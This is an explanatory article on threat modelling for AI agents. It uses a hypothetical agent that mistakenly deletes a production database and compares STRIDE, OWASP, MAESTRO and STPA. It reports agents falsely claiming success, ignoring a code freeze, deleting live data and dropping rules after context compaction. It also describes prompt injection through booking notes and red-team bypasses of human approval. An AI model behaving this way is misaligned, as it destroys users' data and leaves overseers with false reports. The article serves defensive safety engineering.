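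*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so some apparent detections may have been false alarms.

With the maintenance agent, an incomplete list of volumes could be more dangerous than a cloud service outage. A STRIDE review would cover the outage under denial of service. It would cover an incomplete list mainly as a result of tampering, although an ordinary software fault could produce the same list.

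*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured false reports by comparing agents' claims with the state of a database. Among agents designed to announce when they had finished, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of test tasks involving personal apps, were false claims of success. Language models that judged the runs often accepted these claims because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A company that uses a second model to check the first could miss failures for the same reason.

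Omitted steps and false reports often occur together. In Salesforce's training exercise *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks*, a company's quarterly compliance report never reaches the regulator, yet the agent reports that it completed every step. One possible explanation is that the agent's permission to send email had expired without triggering an alert. Salesforce uses the exercise to argue that even the best STRIDE analysis will miss some risks that come from how people use agents.

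#### Stale context

During a long job, the program that runs the maintenance agent may save space by replacing the earlier conversation, including the instruction to stay on staging, with a summary. This is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested whether such summaries kept three rules against cheating on a programming test. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

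An agent that forgets a requirement about its output can sometimes recover it from the work it has already done, but it cannot recover a forgotten rule about its behaviour this way. For example, the maintenance agent could not infer from a half-finished staging database that it should leave production alone.

How much harm the missing rules cause is less clear. In the programming test, cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules could not explain why it started. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested the effect more directly and found that no model exceeded its authority when it had the full original context or a summary that kept the limits. The rate of violations rose substantially when the summary left the limits out.

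Those results suggest that keeping the rule is enough, but *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model that refused a prohibited action at the start of a conversation would do it by the eleventh turn, although nobody had pressed it to. Instructions to do something lasted better than instructions not to. The tests used stand-ins for real security rules, so the result may not carry over to a rule about production databases.

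#### Spending, interactions and overreliance

Security reviews cover spending when an attacker causes it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to language-model systems and includes "token wasting", in which an adversary uses up tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The severity score rises if the adversary needs no special privileges. An agent that keeps retrying a failed job can run up the same bill, but there is no adversary whose privileges a reviewer could score.

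Harmful interactions are hard to find by examining one part at a time. At the booking company, the backup script and the deletion command would both pass their own tests. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools for agents, concludes that an undetected failure cannot always be attributed to the underlying tool. On this view, the agent, the tool, and the software that connects them should be studied as a whole.

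Many teams would first add a safeguard that requires a person to approve each command, but overreliance undermines it. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. These users are not necessarily careless, since most of the requests may well be harmless. But someone who has approved hundreds of safe commands is likely to read the next one less closely.

### Does good threat modelling already cover accidents?

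Experienced threat modellers could fairly object that this criticism applies only to a narrow version of threat modelling. The question "What can go wrong?" does not refer to intent, and Shostack writes that it is not limited to security because every project has risks. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* recommends threat modelling to anyone concerned about the privacy, safety and security of their system. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, argues that the four questions work for any type of software, including AI models.

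Definitions of the STRIDE categories also vary. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* limits tampering to malicious changes, but Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a table of definitions taken from Shostack's book, describes it as modifying something on disk, on a network or in memory. A chart that Shostack used to train teams at Microsoft defines denial of service as denying or degrading service to users, with no mention of motive. Under these broader definitions, the mistaken deletion counts as both tampering and denial of service.

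A competent STRIDE review would also flag the broad token and the shared backups, as the table for the maintenance agent shows. The remedy for the token is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Limiting the token to staging and moving the backups to a separate account would protect the bookings even if nobody had predicted the accident. The agent's call to delete the production volume would fail, and if the agent found another credential and deleted the volume anyway, the company could restore the bookings from the backups.

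This is a strong argument for doing the review. The review limits the damage an agent can do, but the company still does not know what could trigger a deletion. O'Reilly's *when an agent deletes the production database* describes the PocketOS case as overly broad, long-lived credentials combined with an agent that did something unexpected. A STRIDE review could have found the credentials, but it would not have shown why an agent with a routine task might start deleting volumes.

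The missing explanation matters when the agent has to work on production. When the booking company's engineers name production in a request, the agent needs a token that can change live data. If an engineer asks it to remove cancelled bookings from last year, a token that allows this will usually also let the agent delete bookings it should keep. Narrowing the token further would stop the agent from doing the job.

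The company may also leave the broad token in place after a reviewer flags it. If the reviewer describes the danger as theft, the company can accept the risk on the grounds that no outsider has access to the server. That is a reasonable response to the risk of theft, but the agent could still cause damage with the token by mistake.

Other remedies depend on the trigger. If the agent chose the wrong volume because its name was unclear, the engineers should label the volumes. If a summary dropped the rule about staging, they should add the rule again after each summary. Neither remedy follows from the six STRIDE categories. Even separate backups are useless if the agent has been saving empty files while reporting success, a possibility the review may not have considered.

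In its analysis of the flight-booking agent, Bishop Fox considers a simple version that handles only internal data and makes no decisions of its own. It says that replacing this agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the STRIDE threats, and takes this as a sign that STRIDE works well there. But an ordinary program does not guess what a volume is for, so a threat list that stays the same after the swap cannot include a wrong guess about a volume's purpose.

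In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) now accepts part of the criticism. He writes that STRIDE may not always address the threats specific to language models, and he adds a checklist that includes over-reliance. He still organises the work around the question "What can go wrong?", which is broad enough to include the mistaken deletion if the team also considers how an honest request could go wrong.

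## How have security frameworks been extended to cover accidents?

Since 2025, several organisations have published threat-modelling guidance or lists of failures for AI agents. Most of these publications still focus on attackers, but almost all include some failures that need no attacker. They differ in how prominently they cover accidents and whether they include the agent's own mistakes or only those of its users.

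### Microsoft's guidance for AI systems

In its guidance on risk in AI systems, Microsoft tells teams to identify assets, the things they want to protect, before they think about attacks. Its examples include sensitive data, users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. It also tells teams to decide early which actions the system must never take, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

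The booking company's main assets would be the hotels' bookings and the backups. One "never do" limit might be that the agent never deletes the production volume. An engineer can write this limit without imagining an attacker, so the team would record the worst outcome before discussing who or what might cause it.

Microsoft then asks teams to describe how the system actually operates, including which tools the agent can call, whether it acts on its own, where a person must approve an action, and how the system enforces that approval. For the maintenance agent, this would reveal the broad token and the lack of approvals.

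The guidance has a section on accidental misuse, which describes three common patterns:

- **Overestimation of intelligence.** Users treat the system's output as expert judgement.
- **Unintended use.** Users apply the output outside its intended context, or assume that safeguards exist when they don't.
- **Overreliance.** Users accept wrong or incomplete output, usually because the design makes errors hard to spot.

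All three are mistakes by users. An engineer who assumes that the agent can tell which volume is live has overestimated it, but no pattern covers the agent choosing the wrong volume. Microsoft addresses that kind of error elsewhere in the guidance, where it warns that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so teams have to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes. It also recommends controls for cases where the model misunderstands the user, such as least privilege and human approval for irreversible actions. The aim is to limit the damage, since no team can guarantee perfect behaviour.

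This guidance therefore covers accidents, but a team that relied on the three patterns would list its engineers' mistakes and could leave out the agent's. The "never do" limits help fill this gap because they apply whatever the cause, though they still need to be enforced, as the Replit case showed.

### Microsoft's lists of failure modes

Microsoft has also published lists of ways AI systems can fail. Its 2019 list for machine learning had two main categories: intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and unintentional failures, or accidents, which need no adversary.

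Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) divides failures into security and safety failures. A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, for example by giving some users worse service than others. The taxonomy also separates failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

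*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes. The team identified them through failure mode and effects analysis, a reliability engineering method in which analysts work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The team interviewed outside developers, reviewed designs and tried to make agents fail in tests.

Several entries on the list can occur without an attacker, including hallucinations, misinterpretation of instructions, incorrect permissions, resource exhaustion and excessive agency. However, the list's main division is between safety and security failures, and the mistaken deletion involves both. Misinterpretation of instructions is a safety failure, while incorrect permissions and any loss of availability are security failures. If a company assigns safety and security to different teams, each may see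 only part of the accident.

Bryan and colleagues also list the effects of failures, and these fit accidents better. One is "impact outside intended environment", which can be benign or adversarial. It would cover a maintenance agent that changes production when it should be working on staging, whatever the reason.

Microsoft recommends using the taxonomy during design, in addition to a team's normal threat modelling. Each entry lists its potential effects, where it is likely to occur and sample scenarios. However, the only case study describes an attack in which someone corrupts an email assistant's memory.

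Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven entries:

- compromised plugins and other components from outside suppliers
- goal hijacking, where hostile instructions redirect the agent
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- hidden instructions in images and on screens
- misleading data that an adversary introduces early in a session
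- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of an agent's internal design, which helps attackers

Microsoft describes all seven in terms of attack or exploitation, probably because its evidence came from a year of red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teamers find failures they can trigger on purpose and are less likely to notice that an agent sometimes misreads a volume's name during a routine job.

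Some of their findings are still useful for modelling accidents. The failure they exploited most consistently was a bypass of human approval. They wore people down with repeated requests, or reached a harmful result through small steps that each seemed too minor to review. A long clean-up job could create the same conditions without anyone planning it.

The 2025 taxonomy therefore has real entries for accidents, although they are scattered, and the 2026 update adds none that is specifically about them.

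### OWASP's list for agentic applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks in web applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list for agents. Teams can check their design against each of the ten entries and use the suggested mitigations.

The table shows which entries could occur at the booking company without an attacker. The descriptions are based on the launch post and the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

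| Entry | What it covers | Example with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Someone redirects the agent, often with hidden instructions | None, since it needs an attacker |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | The agent deletes the wrong volume |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it has inherited | The agent uses the cloud token on production during a staging job |
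| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | Compromised tools, prompts or plugins change the agent's behaviour | None, though a faulty plugin could have the same effect |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe commands without isolation or review | The agent runs a clean-up script that also removes live files |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Poisoned memory affects later behaviour | None, though an out-of-date note could have the same effect |
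| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Unprotected messages allow spoofing or injection | None, since it needs an attacker |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | A reporting agent relies on the maintenance agent's false claim that a backup worked |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust the agent too much and approve harmful actions | An engineer approves a deletion because the explanation sounds confident |
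| ASI10 Rogue agents | Compromised or misaligned agents cause harm while appearing legitimate | The agent ignores a code freeze |

Six of the ten entries can happen by accident, and tool misuse is the closest match for the mistaken deletion. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, describes this entry as the unsafe use of legitimate tools, often because of ambiguous instructions or excessive access. But its example is typosquatting, in which an attacker uses a name similar to a genuine tool's. A team that learned the entry from this example might look for fake tools and overlook ambiguous instructions.

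Sotiropoulos and colleagues place the Replit deletion under rogue agents, which they associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. TechRepublic describes rogue agents as acting "maliciously". Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction, but the deletion alone is not evidence of malice. Tool misuse would be a safer label because it does not imply a motive. It also draws attention to the agent's permissions, which a company can change more easily than the model's behaviour.

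OWASP also introduced the principle of least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond least privilege. For example, the maintenance agent might need a token that can delete volumes, but the company could still require it to propose each deletion and wait for approval. The principle is useful against accidents, even though OWASP has no separate category for them and the incidents it names are mostly attacks.

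### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model at the bottom to the wider group of agents and services at the top. Analysts look for threats in each layer and for chains of events that cross several layers.

Every layer can fail with no attacker, as these examples from the booking company show.

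| Layer | Possible accident |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model takes an unclear volume name to mean an old copy of staging. |
| 2. Data operations | The agent works from an out-of-date list of volumes. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The surrounding program runs the deletion without comparing it with the request. |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The production volume holds the only backups. |
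| 5. Observability | The monitoring system checks that a backup file exists, but not that it contains any data. |
| 6. Security and compliance | The access policy allows a routine job to delete live data. |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Another agent notices the missing database and replaces it with an empty one, which hides the loss. |

The mistaken deletion begins in layer 1, passes through layer 3 and becomes permanent in layer 4. MAESTRO encourages analysts to trace such sequences, which a part-by-part STRIDE review can miss.

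In practice, Leath and Huang (2026) mostly use MAESTRO to trace attacks. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a tool they built that scans an agent's code and assigns the threats it finds to MAESTRO's layers. They tested it on an assistant that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats.

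Leath and Huang found that nothing checked the model's output before the tools acted on it. They present this as a route for prompt injection, which could give an attacker control of the shell and the database. The missing check is just as dangerous when the model makes a mistake without an attacker involved, but they don't discuss that possibility.

Developers can run TITO whenever they propose a code change and have it report only the threats that the change introduces. This helps because an agent's tools and instructions change often. However, the scan mainly covers layers 1 to 3. It could flag the missing check in the maintenance agent's program, but it would probably miss that the backups are on the production volume, because that is a fact about the company's cloud account.

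### Asset-centred threat modelling

Microsoft advises starting from assets, and *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) proposed a more formal, seven-step method for doing so, along with a tool that helps analysts identify assets and threats. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) developed a different asset-centric approach at Intel in *Threat Modeling for AI*.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define eight types of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters. They also define nine capabilities an attacker might gain over an asset. Four involve reading it, four involve changing it, and one involves making it unavailable. "Contribute", for example, means adding data to an asset without being able to read the rest.

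Analysts follow these steps:

1. List the capabilities that an attacker could gain over each asset in the system.
2. Add assumptions about components from outside, such as a model that another company trained.
3. Break each known attack down into the minimum capabilities that it requires.
4. Compare the lists to see which attacks are possible.
5. Choose mitigations.

Let *F* be the set of asset-capability pairs that an attacker could gain, and let *R* be the set that an attack requires. The attack is possible if

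for every (*a*, *c*) in *R*, there is some (*a*, *c′*) in *F* such that *c′* includes *c*.

To succeed, the attacker needs sufficient capability over every asset the attack requires. Suppose an attacker wants to get a banned advertisement past an image filter by training the filter to accept any picture with a certain hidden pattern. The attacker has to contribute pictures to the training data and put the pattern into the advertisement. If either step is impossible, the attack fails. The team can reuse its analysis of the system, so when researchers discover a new attack, the team only has to add that attack's requirements and compare them with the attacker's capabilities.

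At the booking company, this method would find the risk from booking notes, because a guest who writes a note can add to the agent's input and so influence its output. Like the attack tree, the method would miss the mistaken deletion, because *F* records only what an attacker could gain.

A team could adapt the published method by also listing the agent's own capabilities. The maintenance agent can make arbitrary changes to the production volume, which under these definitions includes deleting the volume. Listing that capability would make the danger immediately clear, but this step is not part of the published method, which does not cover accidents.

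### Separating the source from the outcome

Many lists of security risks mix causes with results. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives the example of prompt injection and unauthorised access, which these lists often treat as the same kind of risk. Prompt injection is a source of risk, whereas unauthorised access is a result, and one incident can involve both.

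*AgentDoG* therefore gives each incident three labels:

- **Risk source**, where the problem came from. There are eight, such as a malicious user or unreliable information.
- **Failure mode**, what the agent did wrong. There are eleven, such as flawed planning or improper tool use.
- **Real-world harm**, what damage followed. There are ten kinds, such as financial harm or loss of privacy.

Two of the eight sources need no attacker: incorrect or outdated information that the agent picks up from its surroundings, and failures in the agent's own reasoning. The failure modes also suit accidents. For example, "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" includes changing files on ambiguous instructions without checking or making a backup. The source is labelled separately from the failure mode, so an analyst can use the same failure mode for an accident and an attack.

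The researchers use these labels to train models that review an agent's whole sequence of actions, since an intermediate step can be harmful even when the final answer looks fine. Design teams can use the labels too, but the labels are mainly for classifying what an agent has done.

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) use a simpler scheme with three sources of harm: an honest user who is unaware of the danger, a malicious user, and hostile instructions in something the agent reads. They tested coding agents that control a robot arm on tasks involving each source. In one task with an honest user, the agent had to wipe a power strip, but the cloth was wet.

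Sun and Zhang define a run as unsafe if the system enters a harmful state at any step, whoever or whatever caused it. What the agent should have done instead depends on the source, because it should warn an honest user about the danger but refuse a malicious one.

The same volume deletion at the booking company could have any of these sources.

| Source | What happens | *AgentDoG* source label | A control aimed at this source |
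|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | An engineer asks the agent to free space for staging, and it mistakes the production volume for an old copy. | Inherent agent failure | Give the volumes clear names |
| Malicious user | An engineer with a grudge tells the agent to delete the production volume. | Malicious user instruction | Require a second engineer's approval |
| Injected content | A guest hides a deletion instruction in a booking note, and the agent follows it. | Indirect prompt injection | Keep booking notes away from the agent |

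In all three cases, the cloud provider receives the same call with the same token, and the hotels lose the same bookings. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need the engineer's request and a record of what the agent had read. The last column shows why the source matters, because clear volume names would not stop the engineer with a grudge. Separate backups would help in all three cases.

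The honest-user group contains two kinds of accident. The agent might obey an engineer who names the wrong volume, or it might carry out a sensible request badly. *AgentDoG* has a label for the agent's error, but its detailed list of user inputs contains only malicious instructions, so an honest engineer's wrong instruction has no clear place in it. The accompanying text does mention that user input can be ambiguous or misleading.

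The robot tests support giving honest requests as much attention as attacks. Across five model settings, agents reached an unsafe state in 71–100% of the tasks with an honest user, compared with 82–91% of those with injected instructions. No agent refused or asked for confirmation. Judging from the percentages, there were only 17 honest-user tasks, and Sun and Zhang designed them to be dangerous, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

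### The limits of a checklist

These frameworks make it harder to leave accidents out entirely. They are also quick to use, and a small company with no safety specialist could go through OWASP's ten entries in an afternoon. But a checklist works best for failures similar to those someone has already written down.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists failures with and without an attacker in the same table. One example is an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old". A team that read the table might well think of volumes with misleading names, but it would get less help with the backups, where there is no faulty part to match to an entry.

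General entries have a different weakness, because they name a failure but give no method for finding the conditions under which it can occur. Microsoft tells developers to work out whether each failure mode can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control to detect or prevent it. The booking company could tell immediately that "misinterpretation of instructions" can occur in its system, but the team would have to think of the unclear volume name, the full staging disk and the missing approval step for itself.

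Bryan and colleagues built their taxonomy by applying a systematic procedure to agents in general. A team that uses the taxonomy therefore does not get an analysis of its own system's design. To find the conditions for the mistaken deletion, the booking company would have to start with the commands its agent can give and work out when each would cause a loss.

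## How does STPA find accidents before they happen?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out when a system's own commands could cause a loss. It grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it for aircraft, railways, cars and defence systems. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain its four steps in a handbook for practitioners.

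Leveson's premise is that accidents can arise from unsafe interactions among parts that have not failed. One of the handbook's examples involves car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. The rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

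An engineer who tested the device and the ferry separately would have found nothing wrong with either. Older techniques such as fault trees and failure mode analysis tend to miss cases like this because they mostly trace accidents back to something that broke. The booking company has a similar problem, since its backup script and its provider's deletion command both work as designed.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

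The team first lists the possible losses. Three will do for the booking company:

- **L-1:** Hotels permanently lose booking records.
- **L-2:** Hotels cannot use the booking service when they need it.
- **L-3:** Guests' personal details reach people who should not see them.

The next step is to identify the hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as states of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. The references in brackets show which losses each hazard could cause.

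- **H-1:** The live service does not have a complete and correct set of bookings. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-2:** The company has no copy of the bookings that would survive the loss of the live one. [L-1]
- **H-3:** Copies of guests' details exist outside the protected live service. [L-3]

A hazard does not always end in a loss. If the live bookings disappeared at four in the morning and the company restored them by five, the hotels might never notice.

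The handbook tells analysts to describe a hazard as a state of the whole system, leaving out causes and individual components. "The agent picks the wrong volume" would therefore be a badly written hazard. A team that started from it would look for faults in the agent and might never examine where the backups are.

H-2 is already true at the booking company, because the backups are on the same volume as the database. A disk failure tonight could destroy both, even if nobody makes a mistake. The team has found this danger before discussing the agent, and can fix it now.

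To finish the step, the team turns each hazard into a constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. For H-2, the company must always have a copy of the bookings that would survive the loss of the live one. The team can also write constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if live bookings go missing, the company must detect this and restore them before the hotels need them. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, because the team might overlook a better one.

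### Step 2: the control structure

The team then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Commands go down the diagram and feedback comes back up. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation.

The table below shows the booking company's control structure from top to bottom. The permission layer is the part of the cloud provider's system that checks the token.

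| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The agent | Start a task, stop the agent | The agent's report at the end of the task |
| Agent | The cloud service, through the permission layer | List, create or delete volumes | Names and sizes of volumes, error messages |
| Permission layer | Calls to the cloud service | Allow or reject a call | The token's permissions |
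| Cloud service | Volumes and the databases on them | Create, attach or erase a volume | Which server is using each volume |

The feedback column already shows a design flaw. The cloud service records which server is using each volume, but the agent receives only names and sizes, so it can delete a volume without the information it needs to choose the right one. The engineer gets no feedback until the task is over, when it is too late to stop a deletion.

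Gaps like these are common. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus writes that most developers design the command path thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the feedback path. He adds that software teams' usual data-flow diagrams do not show which arrows are commands and which are feedback.

In a control structure, an arrow from the engineer to the agent means only that the engineer can give the agent instructions. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply the agent will obey them. The Replit agent, for example, ignored a code freeze.

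### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Deleting a volume is sometimes what the company needs, so the team has to specify when it would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas give four types of unsafe control action for the team to check for each command: not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

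The table applies them to the agent's "delete volume" command. The last column turns each unsafe action into a constraint on the agent.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | **UCA-1:** The agent does not delete a temporary copy of the live bookings when the job that needed it ends. [H-3] | The agent must delete temporary copies of live data when the job ends. |
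| Given | **UCA-2:** The agent deletes the volume that holds the live bookings. [H-1, H-2] | The agent must not delete a volume that holds live bookings. |
| Given | **UCA-3:** The agent deletes a volume that holds the only usable backups. [H-2] | The agent must not delete the only usable backups. |
| Wrong time or order | **UCA-4:** While moving the database, the agent deletes the old volume before checking the copy on the new one. [H-1, H-2] | The agent must check the new copy before it deletes the old volume. |
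| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because deletion is a single call | None |

The mistaken deletion is both UCA-2 and UCA-3, because the live bookings and the backups share a volume. UCA-1 is easier to overlook. A team that reacted to the PocketOS case by forbidding all deletions would leave old copies of guests' details in storage.

The duration type applies only to commands that continue over time. If the provider offered a clean-up job that kept deleting volumes until someone stopped it, the agent could leave the job running too long, and the last row would need an entry.

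Each entry has to describe the true state of the system. The entry "The agent deletes a volume that it wrongly believes is staging" would be a mistake because it mixes the dangerous action with one possible cause. The resulting constraint would cover only that cause, but the agent could delete the same volume for other reasons.

The team also lists unsafe actions that an existing safeguard should catch. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, so the team has to consider what happens if the safeguard fails.

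### Step 4: loss scenarios and the agent's false belief

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe control action might happen. Many of the causes involve the controller's beliefs about the thing it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. They use the term for software as well as people.

A controller can send a disastrous command while working as designed if its model of the system it controls is wrong. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during its descent in 1999, the sensors on them produced false signals. The software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors could behave this way, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

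The maintenance agent's dangerous belief is that a production volume is an old copy of staging. "Belief" here is shorthand for whatever in the model's input and training led it to write the command. Engineers have to infer this belief from what the agent read and wrote, because they can't look it up the way they can look up the value a conventional program has stored for "landed".

The handbook lists several ways a controller's beliefs or decisions can go wrong. The table explains UCA-2 in these terms and gives a design constraint for each scenario.

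| Cause | Scenario | Constraint on the design |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | The list of volumes does not show environments, so the agent guesses from a name. | The list must show which environment each volume belongs to. |
| Wrong feedback | An engineer created production by copying staging's settings, and its volume still has a "staging" label. | The label must come from the provider's record of which server uses the volume. |
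| Late feedback | The agent read the list in the morning, and an engineer moved production to that volume at noon. | The system must check the volume's use immediately before deletion. |
| Misread feedback | The list says "production", but the agent overlooks it in a long output. | A separate program must compare the volume's environment with the task's. |
| Flawed decision rule | The agent can't tell which environment a volume belongs to, and its instructions do not cover that case. | The agent must stop and ask when the environment is unknown. |
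| Unsafe instruction | An engineer asks for a deletion and names the wrong volume. | The engineer must see what the volume contains before the deletion goes ahead. |

Accurate, up-to-date labels would correct several of these false beliefs. They would not help if the agent misread a correct label, so the constraint for that scenario relies on a separate program.

Some scenarios begin with a safe command. Suppose the agent asks the provider to delete an unused volume called "temp", and the connection drops. An engineer then deletes that volume and gives its name to a new production volume. When the surrounding program retries the command an hour later, it deletes the live data, even though the agent made no mistake. To prevent this, every deletion call must use an identifier that the provider never reuses.

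Analysts can cover attacks by asking how an adversary might cause the same false belief or garbled command. STPA-Sec, a variant of STPA, develops this approach further.

STPA revealed the unclear name, the missing feedback and the shared backups, which the earlier methods missed or only partly found. But the example is not a fair test, because the accident was known before the analysis began. A team that had never heard of PocketOS might have listed fewer problems.

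### Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent

Writing down that the agent must not delete live bookings does not stop it from doing so. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn an STPA analysis into rules that software can enforce.

The paper's example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, update events and send emails. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. No attacker is involved and each tool works as it should, but the agent's email about the change reveals the appointment to colleagues.

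Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects, including those who never use it. They ask what each person values and turn that value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. People invited to a meeting value prompt news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. After deciding which losses are important enough to address, Doshi and colleagues write two requirements:

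- Emails about an event must contain only its essential details, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- When the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else who is attending.

The requirements can conflict, because an agent that never sent email would keep every secret but leave Bob waiting in an empty room. They are also too vague for a computer to check, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite them as precise specifications about tool calls.

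The privacy specification forbids the agent from emailing anyone the details of an event they are not attending, or information derived from those details. Bob is attending the meeting but not the appointment, so the agent may tell him the new time but not the reason for the change. The other specification requires the agent to send one email to every attendee directly after each update.

Doshi and colleagues then sort the rules into four enforcement tiers. The last column of the table shows how these tiers apply to the maintenance agent.

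| Tier | What happens | Calendar agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The system always refuses | Putting private data into an email | Deleting a volume that a production server is using |
| Mustlist | The system requires an action | Emailing each attendee after an update | Checking the new copy before deleting the old volume |
| Allowlist | The action goes ahead without a prompt | Sending each attendee the first email about a change | Deleting an unused staging volume |
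| Confirmation | The user decides | Including private information in an email | Deleting a volume whose environment is unknown |

Developers can choose how strict to be. A cautious developer could block all email once the agent has read the calendar. A more permissive one could hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or allow emails that follow an approved template. In every case, Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to intercept each tool call before it runs, so safety does not depend on the agent following the rules.

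That program needs reliable information about tools and data. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which descriptions of a tool's behaviour are optional and minimal. Doshi and colleagues would require at least three labels for each tool: what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The program could then stop confidential data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. If a label was "unsure", the program could prompt the user.

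The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If the production volume were labelled "staging", the program would allow the deletion that the agent wrongly proposed. Doshi and colleagues think companies can probably trust the labels on their own tools, but that tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

To test the idea, the researchers modelled the system in Alloy, a language for building logical models of software. The model includes the tools, the messages between them, the labels and the steps an agent could take. They also defined the hazardous outcomes, such as private data reaching a tool that should not receive it. Alloy's analyser then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed limit.

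Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none with the rules in place, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the attendees. If the model is accurate, this search rules out violations in sequences within the length limit. It does not cover longer sequences or mistakes in the labels.

Doshi and colleagues present a proposal and a feasibility model, but they have not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls. They therefore cannot say how often it would block useful work or how much effort the labels would take.

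### Loss of control at an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a larger system, a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition does not require the agent to have hostile aims.

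The imaginary company is based on real AI developers' published documents, as well as regulation and research. Its control structure has an oversight team at the top, followed by a software engineer, the agent, and the company's code.

One unsafe control action highlighted in the analysis is the oversight team shutting down an agent too late, after it has already produced harmful output. The team might recognise the problem but take too long to get approval for a shutdown, or the warning might sit in a queue. Neither involves a broken part. Such a delay is plausible, because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe, in public documents, reviewing agents' work after a session has ended.

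The booking company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its engineers can stop the maintenance agent, but the deletion is a single call, so someone would have to be watching at that moment and react almost instantly. A stop button therefore can't be the main protection against a deletion, though it can limit a long series of mistakes.

Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA, one of which checks whether a planned system of control is complete. With it, they found that public documents describe four important control actions, including pausing or restricting an agent, without saying who performs them. The documents also say who can widen an agent's deployment but not who can narrow it. The companies may have assigned these duties without disclosing it.

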